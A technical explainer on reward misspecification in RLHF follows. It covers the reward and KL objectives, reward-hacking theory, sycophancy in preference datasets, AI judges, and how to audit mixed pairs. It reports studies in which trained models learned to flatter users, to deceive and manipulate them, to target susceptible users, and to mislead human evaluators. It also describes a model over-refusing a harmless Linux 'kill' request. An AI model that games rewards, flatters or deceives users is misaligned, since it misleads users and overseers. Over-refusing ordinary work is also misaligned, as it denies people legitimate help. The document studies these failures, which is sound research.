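# Reward misspecification in RLHF: where bias is amplified, which deployed systems are exposed, and what practitioners can do

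## How RLHF works and why its reward is never exact

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. People pick the better of two answers to the same request. A separate model, the reward model, learns to predict those picks and gives any answer a single score. Training then adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring answers. Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and Atari games, and later on summarising text. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) calls it the central method for fine-tuning the leading language models.

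RLHF is appealing because most people can tell a good explanation from a bad one even if they couldn't write the good one, let alone a formula for it. But the language model trains on a score fitted to a sample of some people's choices, and wherever that score differs from what people want, training follows the score.

### The pipeline

The starting point is a pretrained model, a network that has learned to continue text and has no particular habit of answering questions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described with unusual openness how OpenAI turned one such model, GPT-3, into an assistant called InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate such examples on some 13,000 prompts. This step is supervised fine-tuning. The model that comes out of it usually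 serves as the reference policy, the fixed point from which later training may stray only so far. ("Policy" is the reinforcement-learning word for the model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt.)

For about 33,000 prompts, the contractors then ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst. A ranking of four contains six pairwise comparisons and a ranking of nine contains 36, so each ranking gave the team many comparisons, though they were far from independent. The team built the reward model by replacing the last layer of a fine-tuned model with one that outputs a single number, then training the resulting model on the comparisons. In the last stage, the language model wrote responses to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusted the language model to make high-scoring responses more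 likely. No person labelled anything in this stage. A team can repeat the process with new comparisons of the latest model's responses, but most of OpenAI's comparisons used responses from the supervised models.

The step from picks to scores rests on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into ratings. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ and $y'$ for two responses, and $r(x,y)$ for the reward of response $y$. The probability that a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$ is then

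$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time; a response whose reward is higher by 1 wins about 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 3 wins about 95%. Training sets the reward model's parameters to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the winning response and $y_l$ the losing one.

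Policy optimisation then looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The left-hand term is the expected reward: draw a prompt $x$ from the training prompts $D$, let the policy write a response, score it, and average. In the penalty, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log\big(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows, in units called nats, as they part. The KL coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of parting, so a smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimisation. (Some papers write $\beta$ for the inverse of this weight, and their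 formulas need converting.)

The penalty keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model is accurate and preserves variety, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) explain in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Without it, Casper and colleagues report, language models often learn to produce nonsense that scores well. Rafailov and colleagues' method, DPO, uses the exact solution of this objective to train the policy directly on the comparisons, with no separate reward model. DPO still fits a reward under the Bradley–Terry assumption, but the policy itself represents that reward, and the difficulties of inferring rewards from comparisons remain.

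### What misspecification is and is not

Reward misspecification is any systematic difference between the proxy reward, the score that training optimises, and the true reward, the quality the designers want. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition, under which a proxy is misspecified only when it ranks responses in a different order from the true reward. That definition is too narrow for RLHF because it ignores errors in the size of reward differences. A proxy may correctly rank a tactful answer above a blunt one but exaggerate the difference between them tenfold. Since the objective weighs differences in reward against $\beta$, the exaggeration alone can make the model nearly stop giving the blunt answer.

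More data reduces the effect of random label noise but does not correct systematic error. Raters sometimes click the wrong button or waver between two answers of nearly equal merit. These errors fall equally on both sides, so raters still choose the better answer more often, and more data makes its lead clearer. But if raters tend to prefer confident answers whether or not they are correct, more comparisons from the same raters will only give a more precise estimate of that bias.

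A good reward can still produce a bad model. Casper and colleagues point out that a policy may do badly in deployment even if every reward in training was correct, because it learned to pursue something that only correlated with the real goal on the training prompts. Reinforcement learning is also unstable and may fail to find the high-scoring behaviour. A rough way to check whether the reward is at fault is to have the reward model score the bad response and a good response to the same prompt. If the bad response scores higher, the reward is at fault, and if it scores lower, the problem is in the policy's training or in how that training generalised.

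Their survey groups the problems of RLHF in the same way, under human feedback, the reward model and the policy, and adds a fourth category for problems that arise when the reward model and the policy are trained together. It also separates problems that better practice within RLHF could fix from those that need another method. For example, it counts careless mistakes by raters as fixable within RLHF, but not the attempt to represent a diverse society with one reward function.

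The true reward is an idealisation and may not exist at all. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, a course lecture on preference data, goes through the conditions under which economists can represent a person's preferences by a single number and finds that essentially none of them hold in RLHF. Preferences drift during labelling, depend on how the question is put, and can be circular. The idea of a true reward is still hard to do without, because anyone who complains that a model flatters its users is appealing to some standard other than what raters picked.

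### What comparisons leave open

Adding 5 to every score on one prompt and subtracting 2 from every score on another leaves the differences within each prompt unchanged. The Bradley–Terry probabilities therefore stay the same, and no number of comparisons could reveal the change. Rafailov and colleagues treat two rewards that differ only by such a shift per prompt as equivalent, and they show that both lead to the same optimal policy. The ambiguity is therefore harmless to the objective above. It mainly misleads people who compare scores across prompts, because a 4 on a medical question is not evidence of a better answer than a 1 on a request for a poem. OpenAI's team had to choose a zero point by convention, and set it so that the contractors' own demonstrations scored zero on average.

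The harmful ambiguity arises because a comparison records which response won but not why. Suppose the winning answers in a dataset are mostly correct and also mostly confident in tone. A reward for correctness fits the data, but a reward for confidence, or for any mixture of the two, fits nearly as well. Casper and colleagues use this pair as an example of how a bias in the pretrained model can persist through RLHF. If confidence and correctness are correlated in the model's answers, the reward model will learn that sounding confident is good, and policy training will reinforce it. Even unlimited data may not resolve the ambiguity if the two stay correlated.

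The learned reward also depends on who makes the comparisons. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions and learns from its customers' feedback. Most customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 80% of students gain 1 unit from seeing other material instead, and the remaining 20% gain 10 units from seeing the grant. Showing the grant is better by 1.2 units on average, but it loses the comparisons 80 to 20, so a Bradley–Terry reward fitted to them scores it about 1.4 lower than the other material. The error arises because the training data doesn't include students' incomes or how much each choice mattered to them.

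Siththaranjan and colleagues call such unseen influences hidden context. They prove that, with hidden context, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks each response by its Borda count, the average probability that it beats the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn evenly from all the alternatives, and a reward model that can represent any reward function, so the result describes the method under ideal conditions. Income is one example of hidden context, and the standard used to judge responses is another. One public dataset mixes comparisons made for helpfulness with comparisons made for harmlessness, and a single reward model trained on both has no input indicating which standard applied.

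Reward models are also limited by finite training data and finite capacity. OpenAI's reward model had 6 billion parameters, while the largest policy had 175 billion. In a test across groups of contractors, such models predicted the preferences of people whose labels they had trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other people 69.6% of the time. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) gives 60–75% as the usual maximum. No model could eliminate all of this error, because OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. If each verdict on a pair is an independent draw with the same probability for every rater, a perfect predictor's accuracy would be about 73% if all the disagreement came from pairs that are pure toss-ups, and about 84% if it were spread evenly over all pairs. An accuracy of 72% is therefore compatible with either a nearly perfect reward model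 or a distinctly faulty one.

The training prompts also differ from the prompts users send. OpenAI took most of its prompts from the Playground, a web page for trying out models, and left out prompts from products that customers had built on the models. Over 96% of the dataset was in English. The contractors rated responses to requests that other people had written, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a rater who only reads a prompt may misunderstand what its writer meant.

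Lambert and Calandra group several of these gaps under the term "objective mismatch". The reward model is trained to predict people's choices, the policy is trained to raise a score, and evaluators measure something else, such as benchmark results or the opinions of new users. Nothing in the mathematics ensures that these three agree, but engineers tend to assume that the model is improving as long as the reward is rising. One of their examples is a Llama 2 chat model, from Meta, that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process because it confused the computing term with violence. Lambert has since described reward-model accuracy as "a proxy for a proxy".

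### How exact would a safe reward have to be?

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) examines when a proxy can leave things out without ever misleading. It calls a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if, for some pair of policies, the proxy gives the higher value to one and the true reward gives the higher value to the other. If no such pair exists, the rewards are *unhackable*, and a policy change that raises the proxy's value can never lower the true reward's value.

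Their example is a cleaning robot. The owner values three clean rooms equally, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot must decide for each room whether to clean it or not, this proxy is unhackable, as one can check by going through the eight possible plans. Now let the robot randomise. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times in ten earns 0.9 from the proxy and 1.9 from the owner's true reward. A robot that cleans only the attic earns 1 from each. The proxy favours the worse robot. (These last numbers are an illustration and do not come from the paper.)

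The theorem generalises this to any set of policies in which one can vary the action probabilities slightly in every direction and remain inside the set. The set of all policies that randomise is one example. Over such a set, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. The same holds if we consider only policies that do nearly as well as possible on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones. A summary on the Alignment Forum by one of the paper's authors, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, extends the result to policies close to a given base policy, which matters here because the KL penalty keeps the model close to a reference policy. The restriction does not apply to finite sets of policies, such as the robot's eight plans, but a language model samples its words and is not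 confined to a finite set.

The proof covers finite environments in which the reward depends on the current state and action. Text generation fits if the vocabulary and length are limited and the text so far counts as the state. The result's weakness is that a reward counts as hackable if it misranks a single pair of policies, even if training would never come near either of them. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. They recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deploying it.

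A reward can be useful without meeting the theorem's standard of exactness. OpenAI trained InstructGPT with a reward model that agreed with its own raters less than three-quarters of the time, yet the contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a looser definition that seems to suit practice better. A proxy need only correlate with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy, and reward hacking occurs only if the optimised policy ends up with less true reward than the base policy had. An inexact reward may meet that standard. Some errors are harmless, and some may even help. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that errors on responses with a low proxy reward, or on responses the initial policy almost never gives, have a negligible effect on policy-gradient training, which includes PPO. Mediocre responses can hold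 up such training for a long time, and a reward that wrongly scores them too low may help the policy move past them sooner.

The objection is sound, but it does not show that a reward that is right on average can be trusted. Suppose that on some prompt the reference policy gives a correct answer 60% of the time, a plain wrong answer 39% of the time, and a flattering wrong answer 1% of the time, and that the reward model scores these 1, 0 and 3. Among pairs of responses drawn from the reference policy in which exactly one is correct, the reward model prefers the correct one 97.5% of the time. Few reward models do as well. Yet a policy that maximises this reward without a penalty will always give the flattering wrong answer. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) contains a similar small example, in which RLHF lowers the rate of truly acceptable outputs although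 the reward looks predictive in training. The average size of the error is of little use to a practitioner, because the outcome depends on the size and direction of the error on the responses that optimisation moves the policy towards.

### Judges, rubrics and automatic checks

Reward no longer comes only from human comparisons, and a training run may combine several sources. According to Wang and colleagues, training with any of these sources optimises an evaluator's numerical score for a prompt and response, and that score leaves out part of what the designers want. One such evaluator is an AI judge, a language model that replaces the human raters. It costs less than they do and isn't affected by fatigue, but its errors follow the same patterns on every prompt, and the policy can learn to produce responses that score well with that particular judge.

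A written rubric lists what a good answer should contain, and a judge marks the answer against the list. The rubric gives some of the reasons for preferring an answer, which a bare comparison doesn't. But an answer earns no credit for anything the rubric omits, and the marks still depend on the judge.

Automatic checks run a program's unit tests or compare a final answer in mathematics with the known solution. A pass means the same on every prompt, so the shift ambiguity disappears, and there are no raters to disagree. But the checks are narrow. If only the final answer is checked, a lucky guess preceded by invented reasoning gets full marks. Checks can also supply data for preference training, since, as Lambert notes, a correct solution can be paired with an incorrect one.

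When designers add such rewards, the error in the total is the weighted sum of the separate errors. These errors may partly cancel, or one may dominate because its source is weighted heavily. Choosing the weights is one more judgement about what people want.

Amplification here means an increase in a bias, by a stated measure, from one stage of the RLHF pipeline to the next. The measure matters because the figures differ. If a model flatters in 10% of its responses before training and 25% after, the share has grown 2.5 times, while the odds have tripled from 1:9 to 1:3. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically how a bias in raters' preferences can produce a model that more readily affirms what its users already believe. Bias can grow during preference data collection, reward model fitting and policy optimisation.

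## Collecting and auditing the preference data

Bias can enter RLHF through the choices people make between two answers, before any model has trained on them. The bias researchers have studied most is sycophancy, which means endorsing what the user believes or wants to hear when accuracy or sound judgement calls for something else. Agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy.

Preference data comes from three sources. Hired raters compare answers by following written instructions. Users react to answers in their own conversations, usually with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and without instructions. AI judges apply whatever criteria the designers give them.

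### Hired raters

In a typical labelling interface, a rater chats with a model, sees two candidate replies and marks which one is better, often on a scale that also records by how much. Teams usually reduce this rating to a win or loss before they train the reward model, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A win means only that the rater preferred that reply to the other, and both may have been wrong.

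Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined which features of a response predict human preference labels in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons that Anthropic collected from crowd-workers. GPT-4 compared the responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression estimated how much each feature changed the chance that people preferred a response, with the other features held fixed. It correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on the same data.

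No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one, and truthfulness also raised the chance. Because the regression holds truthfulness fixed, it shows that when two answers are equally truthful, raters lean towards the one that better matches the user's beliefs. It doesn't directly show that they prefer a false answer that matches those beliefs to a true one that contradicts them.

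Sharma and colleagues also gave people that choice, using 266 common misconceptions. Crowd-workers compared an answer that corrected the misconception and explained the error with one that endorsed it persuasively. Five workers judged each pair without internet access. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise as false. The team had picked each persuasive answer as the best of 4,096 samples, so the experiment measures how raters handle unusually convincing errors and provides little evidence about ordinary ones.

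*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) found that RLHF made models better at persuading human evaluators that wrong answers were right. A team that collects fresh comparisons on its latest model may therefore see more convincing errors and get less reliable labels than in the first round.

More recent evidence suggests that the lean towards agreement varies a great deal between datasets. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) compared HH-RLHF with Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena holds votes by visitors to a public website, who choose between two answers, usually from different models. Community Alignment holds choices by annotators in five countries, collected to study diverse values. An AI grader placed each response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation, and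 also judged whether the user's claim was valid. The researchers measured the lean as the share of pairs in which the preferred response was the more agreeable one, minus the share in which it was the less agreeable one.

| Margin in favour of the more agreeable response (percentage points) | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All graded pairs | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
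| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Many pairs were ties, from 40% in HH-RLHF to 70% in Community Alignment. Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment. Some of this preference for agreement is harmless, since the margin was also large when the user's claim was valid. The worst case was invalid moral or interpersonal claims in Chatbot Arena, where voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. The stakes of the claim had no consistent effect. In Chatbot Arena, the margin rose from 7.8 points for low-stakes claims to 16.3 for high-stakes ones, but in HH-RLHF it fell from 12.5 to 2.9.

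Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these results weaken the simple explanation that raters generally prefer agreement and models learn to flatter from them. That seems right for the average pair, but a team building a relationship-advice service on Chatbot Arena votes would be relying on the claims where the preference for agreement is strongest. The researchers also point out that a dataset with many valid claims may reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to associate agreement with reward in general.

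The grader matched the majority verdict of three human labellers on 275 of 299 test items, and the overall result had the same direction with two other graders. The comparison between datasets is less reliable because they differ in prompts, models, raters and the question raters were asked, and the analysis does not separate the effects of these differences.

A bias can also enter the data without any rater favouring it, if the model's better answers are more likely to contain it (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026, *Alignment Tampering*).

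### Raters under strain

A rater's judgments may change with working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that sustained psychological strain, for example from reading distressing material, shifts raters towards answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation. Raters would then be less likely to prefer answers that move on to practical help. This effect would differ from sycophancy, because a comforting answer need not endorse the user's beliefs.

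A simple calculation shows how much strain on raters could shift the labels. If raters produce 20% of the labels while under strain, and strain raises the chance of choosing the comforting answer by 15 percentage points, the overall chance rises by 3 points, however many labels the team buys. When raters would otherwise split evenly between two answers, a reward model that fits the labels exactly will score the comforting one about 0.12 higher.

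Raters who share an employer, a schedule and a stream of content may also shift their ratings together. With 1,000 raters in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the labels are only as informative as those of about 48 independent raters. Agreement between raters is then poor evidence of quality, because the same strain may be causing them to agree. These numbers are all illustrative, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that nobody has directly measured the correlation among RLHF raters.

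Only the arithmetic of the framework is finished so far. Most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and much less concerns people who rank answers. One of the paper's five predictions is that a rater's preference for answers that validate the user grows with cumulative exposure to distressing content. Outsiders cannot check this because companies keep the records of individual raters. The other four predictions concern the models. For example, the comforting style should be strongest on prompts about trauma or loneliness and close to normal on factual questions, whereas general training for warmth should affect all prompts alike.

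The proposed audit measures this style with features such as how early validation appears in an answer and how much validation there is per piece of practical advice. A planned pilot would test these measures on 200 prompts and three successive training stages of an open model, Tulu 3 8B. The paper reports no results from the pilot. A positive result would show only that the measures detect differences between models, not that strained raters caused them.

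A company with its own labelling records could test the hypothesis more directly by checking whether raters' choices drift within a session or after a run of distressing prompts, while controlling for topic, model version and changes in the instructions. If the drift disappears under those controls, there is little reason to believe in the effect.

### Users' reactions

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings cost little and come from the people the product is for. But unlike comparisons between two answers to the same prompt, they don't control for the difficulty of the request or the mood of the rater, so a high thumbs-up rate may only reflect easy requests or cheerful users. The ratings also come only from users who bother to click. These users often can't tell whether the answer to their question is correct, though they can tell at once whether it is pleasant.

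In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and colleagues (2024) trained models on feedback from simulated users. The models learned to win approval through manipulation and deception. They could also target susceptible users while treating others properly, so an average over all users might hide the behaviour. Because the users were simulated, the experiment shows what such training can produce, but not how often real users would reward it.

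Some developers train on user reactions directly and others use them only to compare models, so readers can't tell from a product's thumbs-up button how its model was trained. Flattery is a practical risk, and OpenAI had to withdraw an update of its GPT-4o model in 2025 because it was overly flattering.

### AI judges

An AI judge's criteria may favour agreement even if nobody intended that. To test this, Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched 3,602 values, derived from a catalogue of real conversations between people and AI, for 20 that were likely to make an automated judge favour sycophantic answers. The selection included supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, which all sound reasonable to ask of an assistant. The researchers then trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, by reinforcement learning against pairs of rubrics, one emphasising a value and the other suppressing it.

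After 1,000 training steps, the models trained with the emphasising rubrics agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than their counterparts. This effect is modest, given that the researchers chose the values because they were likely to cause trouble. Values picked at random increased sycophancy in some cases and reduced it in others. The experiment used only one small model, so it shows a plausible mechanism but not how much harm that mechanism does in commercial training.

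A model judge can also pass on biases from its own training. If a model that tends to comfort users labels the comparisons, a model trained on those labels may learn the same tendency, even if none of its labels came from the original raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk raise this possibility for Tulu 3, whose developers used GPT-4o to rate newly generated comparisons. They warn that as model judges do more of the labelling, a bias could spread from model to model and become hard to trace.

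Shapira and colleagues think their analysis supports feedback based on explicit rules or model oversight, which would avoid inheriting raters' biases. The rubric experiment suggests some caution about that advice. Replacing human raters removes one source of bias, but the written criteria and the AI judge's training become new sources, and both need auditing, as human labels do. Tests of AI judges have also found biases that appear regardless of the rubric, such as a preference for longer answers.

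### When the rater wrote the prompt

A rater might favour an answer that endorses a false belief because it seems kinder to the user, or because the rater shares the belief. Shapira and colleagues observe that the second reason should matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers. Someone whose question rests on a misconception usually holds that misconception. They therefore conjecture that such "author-coupled" labelling leads to more sycophantic rewards and policies than labelling by independent raters. If they are right, thumbs-up data is especially exposed to this problem, because users nearly always rate answers to their own questions.

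Their paper does not test the conjecture, and the other evidence bears on it only indirectly. In the misconception experiment, Sharma and colleagues used only independent crowd-workers, so they had no author-coupled group for comparison. Some of these workers still chose the false answer, which shows that independence does not fully solve the problem. Comparing HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment does not resolve the question either, because the datasets differ in much more than authorship. Lambert lists the choice between the two kinds of labelling as an open research question, and credits John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, with inspiring it.

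A team could test the effect of authorship directly by asking people to write prompts on topics where misconceptions are common, then having both the writers and independent raters label the same answers under the same instructions. With 385 independent labels from each group, the 95% interval for the difference between their win rates would be about ±7 percentage points, which is narrow enough to detect a large effect.

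### Auditing mixed pairs

An audit of a preference dataset checks whether raters favour a feature that the designers don't want to reward. The useful evidence comes from mixed pairs, in which exactly one of two responses to the same prompt has the feature. For example, if the feature is endorsing the user's error, raters comparing two responses that both endorse it can judge which is better written, but not whether endorsement is better than correction. The audit has five steps.

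1. Choose a feature and write a rule for recognising it, such as "the answer endorses a false factual claim made by the user".
2. Find the mixed pairs.
3. For each pair, count how often raters chose the response with the feature, and divide by the number of labels to get a win rate $p$.
4. Convert each win rate to log-odds, $\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, which are zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it.
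5. Average the log-odds, separately for each kind of prompt that matters to the product.

A language model can do much of the tagging. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo tag all 160,800 pairs in HH-RLHF for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were "target" features that the dataset was meant to teach. The other 17 were "spoiler" features, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, that a reward model might learn by accident. An audit should include both kinds, because annotators may choose responses with a spoiler feature mainly when those responses also have a target feature.

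People should check a sample of the tags and look again at pairs where the labelling model contradicts the human choice. Revel and colleagues isolated the 18% of pairs that reward models misranked both before and after training on the dataset. On these pairs, GPT-4 Turbo's choice of the more helpful or harmless response matched the human label only 34% of the time. Some of the human labels may be mistakes, and some pairs may be too ambiguous to have a right answer. But the models may also share a bias that the raters did not have, so agreement between models is not enough reason to overturn a label.

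A simple win rate has the same 95% margin of error as an opinion poll, about $\pm 1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, where $p$ is the win rate and $n$ is the number of labels. With one label each, 385 mixed pairs give a margin of ±5 percentage points when the win rate is near 50%, which is enough to distinguish a win rate of 56% from an even split, but not one of 53%. An audit of several kinds of prompt needs about 385 pairs of each kind for the same precision.

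The formula applies only to independent labels. If each rater labels $m$ pairs and labels from the same rater have correlation $\rho$, the required number of pairs grows by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$. With 20 pairs per rater and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so the same precision takes about 1,120 pairs. Spreading the work over more raters is often cheaper than buying more labels from the same people.

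#### Why the average win rate can mislead

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a difference in reward equals the log-odds of winning. Shapira and colleagues therefore define the bias of the raters on a prompt $x$ as

$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x)}{1-P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x)}\right],$$

where $y_1$ is a random response with the feature and $y_0$ a random response without it, both drawn from the reference policy. The quantity it should predict is the reward gap, the mean reward of responses with the feature minus the mean reward of responses without it, on the same prompt.

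This average can have a different sign from the one the win rate suggests. Take ten mixed pairs of equal weight. On nine of them, raters choose the answer that agrees with the user 60% of the time. On the tenth, the agreeing answer is perhaps dangerous as well as wrong, and raters choose it only 1% of the time. The mean win rate is 54%, which looks like a lean towards agreement. In log-odds, however, each of the nine pairs counts about +0.41 and the tenth counts about −4.60, so the mean is

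$$\frac{9 \times 0.41 - 4.60}{10} \approx -0.09.$$

The fitted reward gap can therefore favour correction even though raters chose agreement more often. The reward model must give a very low score to an answer that almost always loses, and that one score outweighs nine small advantages. Shapira and colleagues prove that the same reversal is possible at any average win rate below 100%.

Extreme pairs are also the hardest to measure. With one label per pair, every win rate is either 0 or 1, so the log-odds are infinite. A common fix adds half a win and half a loss to each pair. If five raters all reject an answer, its estimated log-odds are then $\log(0.5/5.5)$, or about −2.4, whether its true win rate is 1% or 10%. Replacing −4.6 with −2.4 in the example changes the average to about +0.13, which has the wrong sign. Even if the other nine pairs were measured perfectly, the tenth would need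 at least 19 labels, all against the agreeing answer, for the average to be negative.

An auditor should therefore report the win rate and the log-odds together, and collect extra labels on the pairs that look lopsided. When most pairs have only one label, another option is regression, which estimates a feature's log-odds across many pairs at once, as in the analysis of HH-RLHF's 23 features. Regression can also control for length or tone. But it assumes that a feature has the same effect in every pair, so it would average out the single extreme answer in the example.

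#### When the statistic predicts the reward gap

In the simplest case, where the raters' choice probabilities follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly and the reward model has unlimited data and can represent any reward function, the average log-odds equal the reward gap, so the two have the same sign. This is essentially Theorem 4 in the paper by Shapira and colleagues. It is also why a dataset that covers both sides of a political issue may still teach the model to agree with users. Raters can favour the answer that endorses the user whichever side the user is on, so the two groups of prompts don't cancel out.

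Real preferences may not fit the formula. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with two agreeing and two correcting responses in which the average log-odds are +0.32 but the fitted reward gap is −0.07. The preferences are circular. One agreeing response beats the first correcting response 98% of the time, the first correcting response beats the second 94% of the time, and the second beats that same agreeing response 64% of the time. No set of scores can reproduce this circle, so the fitted rewards only approximate the preferences, and here the approximation error is large enough to change the sign of the gap.

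Theorem 5 sets a limit on how far such misfit can mislead. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average absolute error of the reward model's predicted win probabilities on mixed pairs, and suppose that all the true and predicted probabilities on those pairs lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. The reward gap $\Delta(x)$ then satisfies

$$\Delta(x) \;\geq\; B(x) - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}.$$

If the probabilities all lie between 10% and 90% and the average error is two percentage points, the term subtracted is about 0.22. The reward gap is then guaranteed to favour the feature if the average log-odds are above 0.22, equivalent to a steady win rate of about 56%. If some probabilities are as low as 1%, the term rises to about 2.0, and the guarantee requires the equivalent of an 88% win rate. The theorem is therefore most useful where raters are fairly evenly divided. It also assumes unlimited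 training data, so auditing the labels can't replace measuring the reward gap in the finished reward model.

The sign of the reward gap predicts the direction of change under weak optimisation, but stronger optimisation can favour the nine well-liked agreeing answers in the example and almost eliminate the tenth. A slightly negative average gap therefore does not guarantee that the trained model will correct its users.

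### Remedies and their costs

Before paying for a new dataset, a team can have a few hundred mixed pairs relabelled by independent raters, by experts, and by the original raters under revised instructions. If only the experts choose differently, the other raters probably lack the necessary knowledge. If the original raters choose differently under the revised instructions, the old instructions caused the problem. This relabelling costs much less than a full contract with a data vendor. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000, delivered over perhaps six weeks, as a smaller deal, and expects teams to discard a good part of the early batches.

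Having independent labellers, rather than the prompt writers, choose between answers should reduce the bias that arises when labellers confirm their own beliefs, but this is hard to do for conversations. Each new turn continues from the chosen answer, so someone has to choose while the prompt writer waits. Lambert considers multi-turn collection impractical if the writer is not allowed to label. Independent labellers may also misread the prompt, or share the writer's misconception if it is common.

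Revising the instructions to raters is the easiest remedy to try. The new instructions can explain, with worked examples, how to treat a user's false claim, and can ask raters to check the claim before comparing the answers. Teams often leave this out because, as Lambert remarks, buyers of preference data usually don't think to include sycophancy in the criteria they give raters. The low margin in Community Alignment is consistent with the idea that task framing matters, though it can't prove it. The main difficulty is with the labels already collected. Mixing them with new ones would train a single reward model on two standards, so the team must either relabel the affected pairs or drop them.

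Expert labels help when raters can't tell that an answer is wrong. Sharma and colleagues take their results on hard misconceptions as a sign that non-expert feedback alone may not eliminate sycophancy. Experts cost more per label, and vendors book specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding weeks ahead. A team can save money by sending experts only the pairs on which ordinary raters disagree or are likely to be fooled. Disagreement alone is a poor guide because ordinary raters may all prefer a persuasive wrong answer.

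Adding more ordinary raters is a weaker substitute. If each rater independently picks the correct answer 60% of the time, a majority of five gets it right 68% of the time, at five times the price. Voting makes the result worse on questions where most people are mistaken. If each rater picks the correct answer only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time.

Balancing the preference pairs changes the dataset instead of the raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend auditing and reweighting the dataset by the validity of the user's claim, the user's openness to disagreement and the type of content. A team can also add pairs in which the user is wrong and a good correction is preferred to a pleasant endorsement. The aim is to make agreement with the user a poor predictor of which response is preferred, unless the user is right. This requires someone to establish which claims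 are true, but many moral and personal questions have no agreed answer.

Reweighting also wastes data. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pairs contain a false claim by the user, and a team gives each of them nine times the normal weight so that together they count as much as the other 900. The weighted dataset is then about as informative as 360 equally weighted pairs, by the standard formula for effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, where $w$ is the weight of each pair. Labelling mistakes among the 100 also count nine times. Collecting more pairs of the rare kind avoids both problems but costs more.

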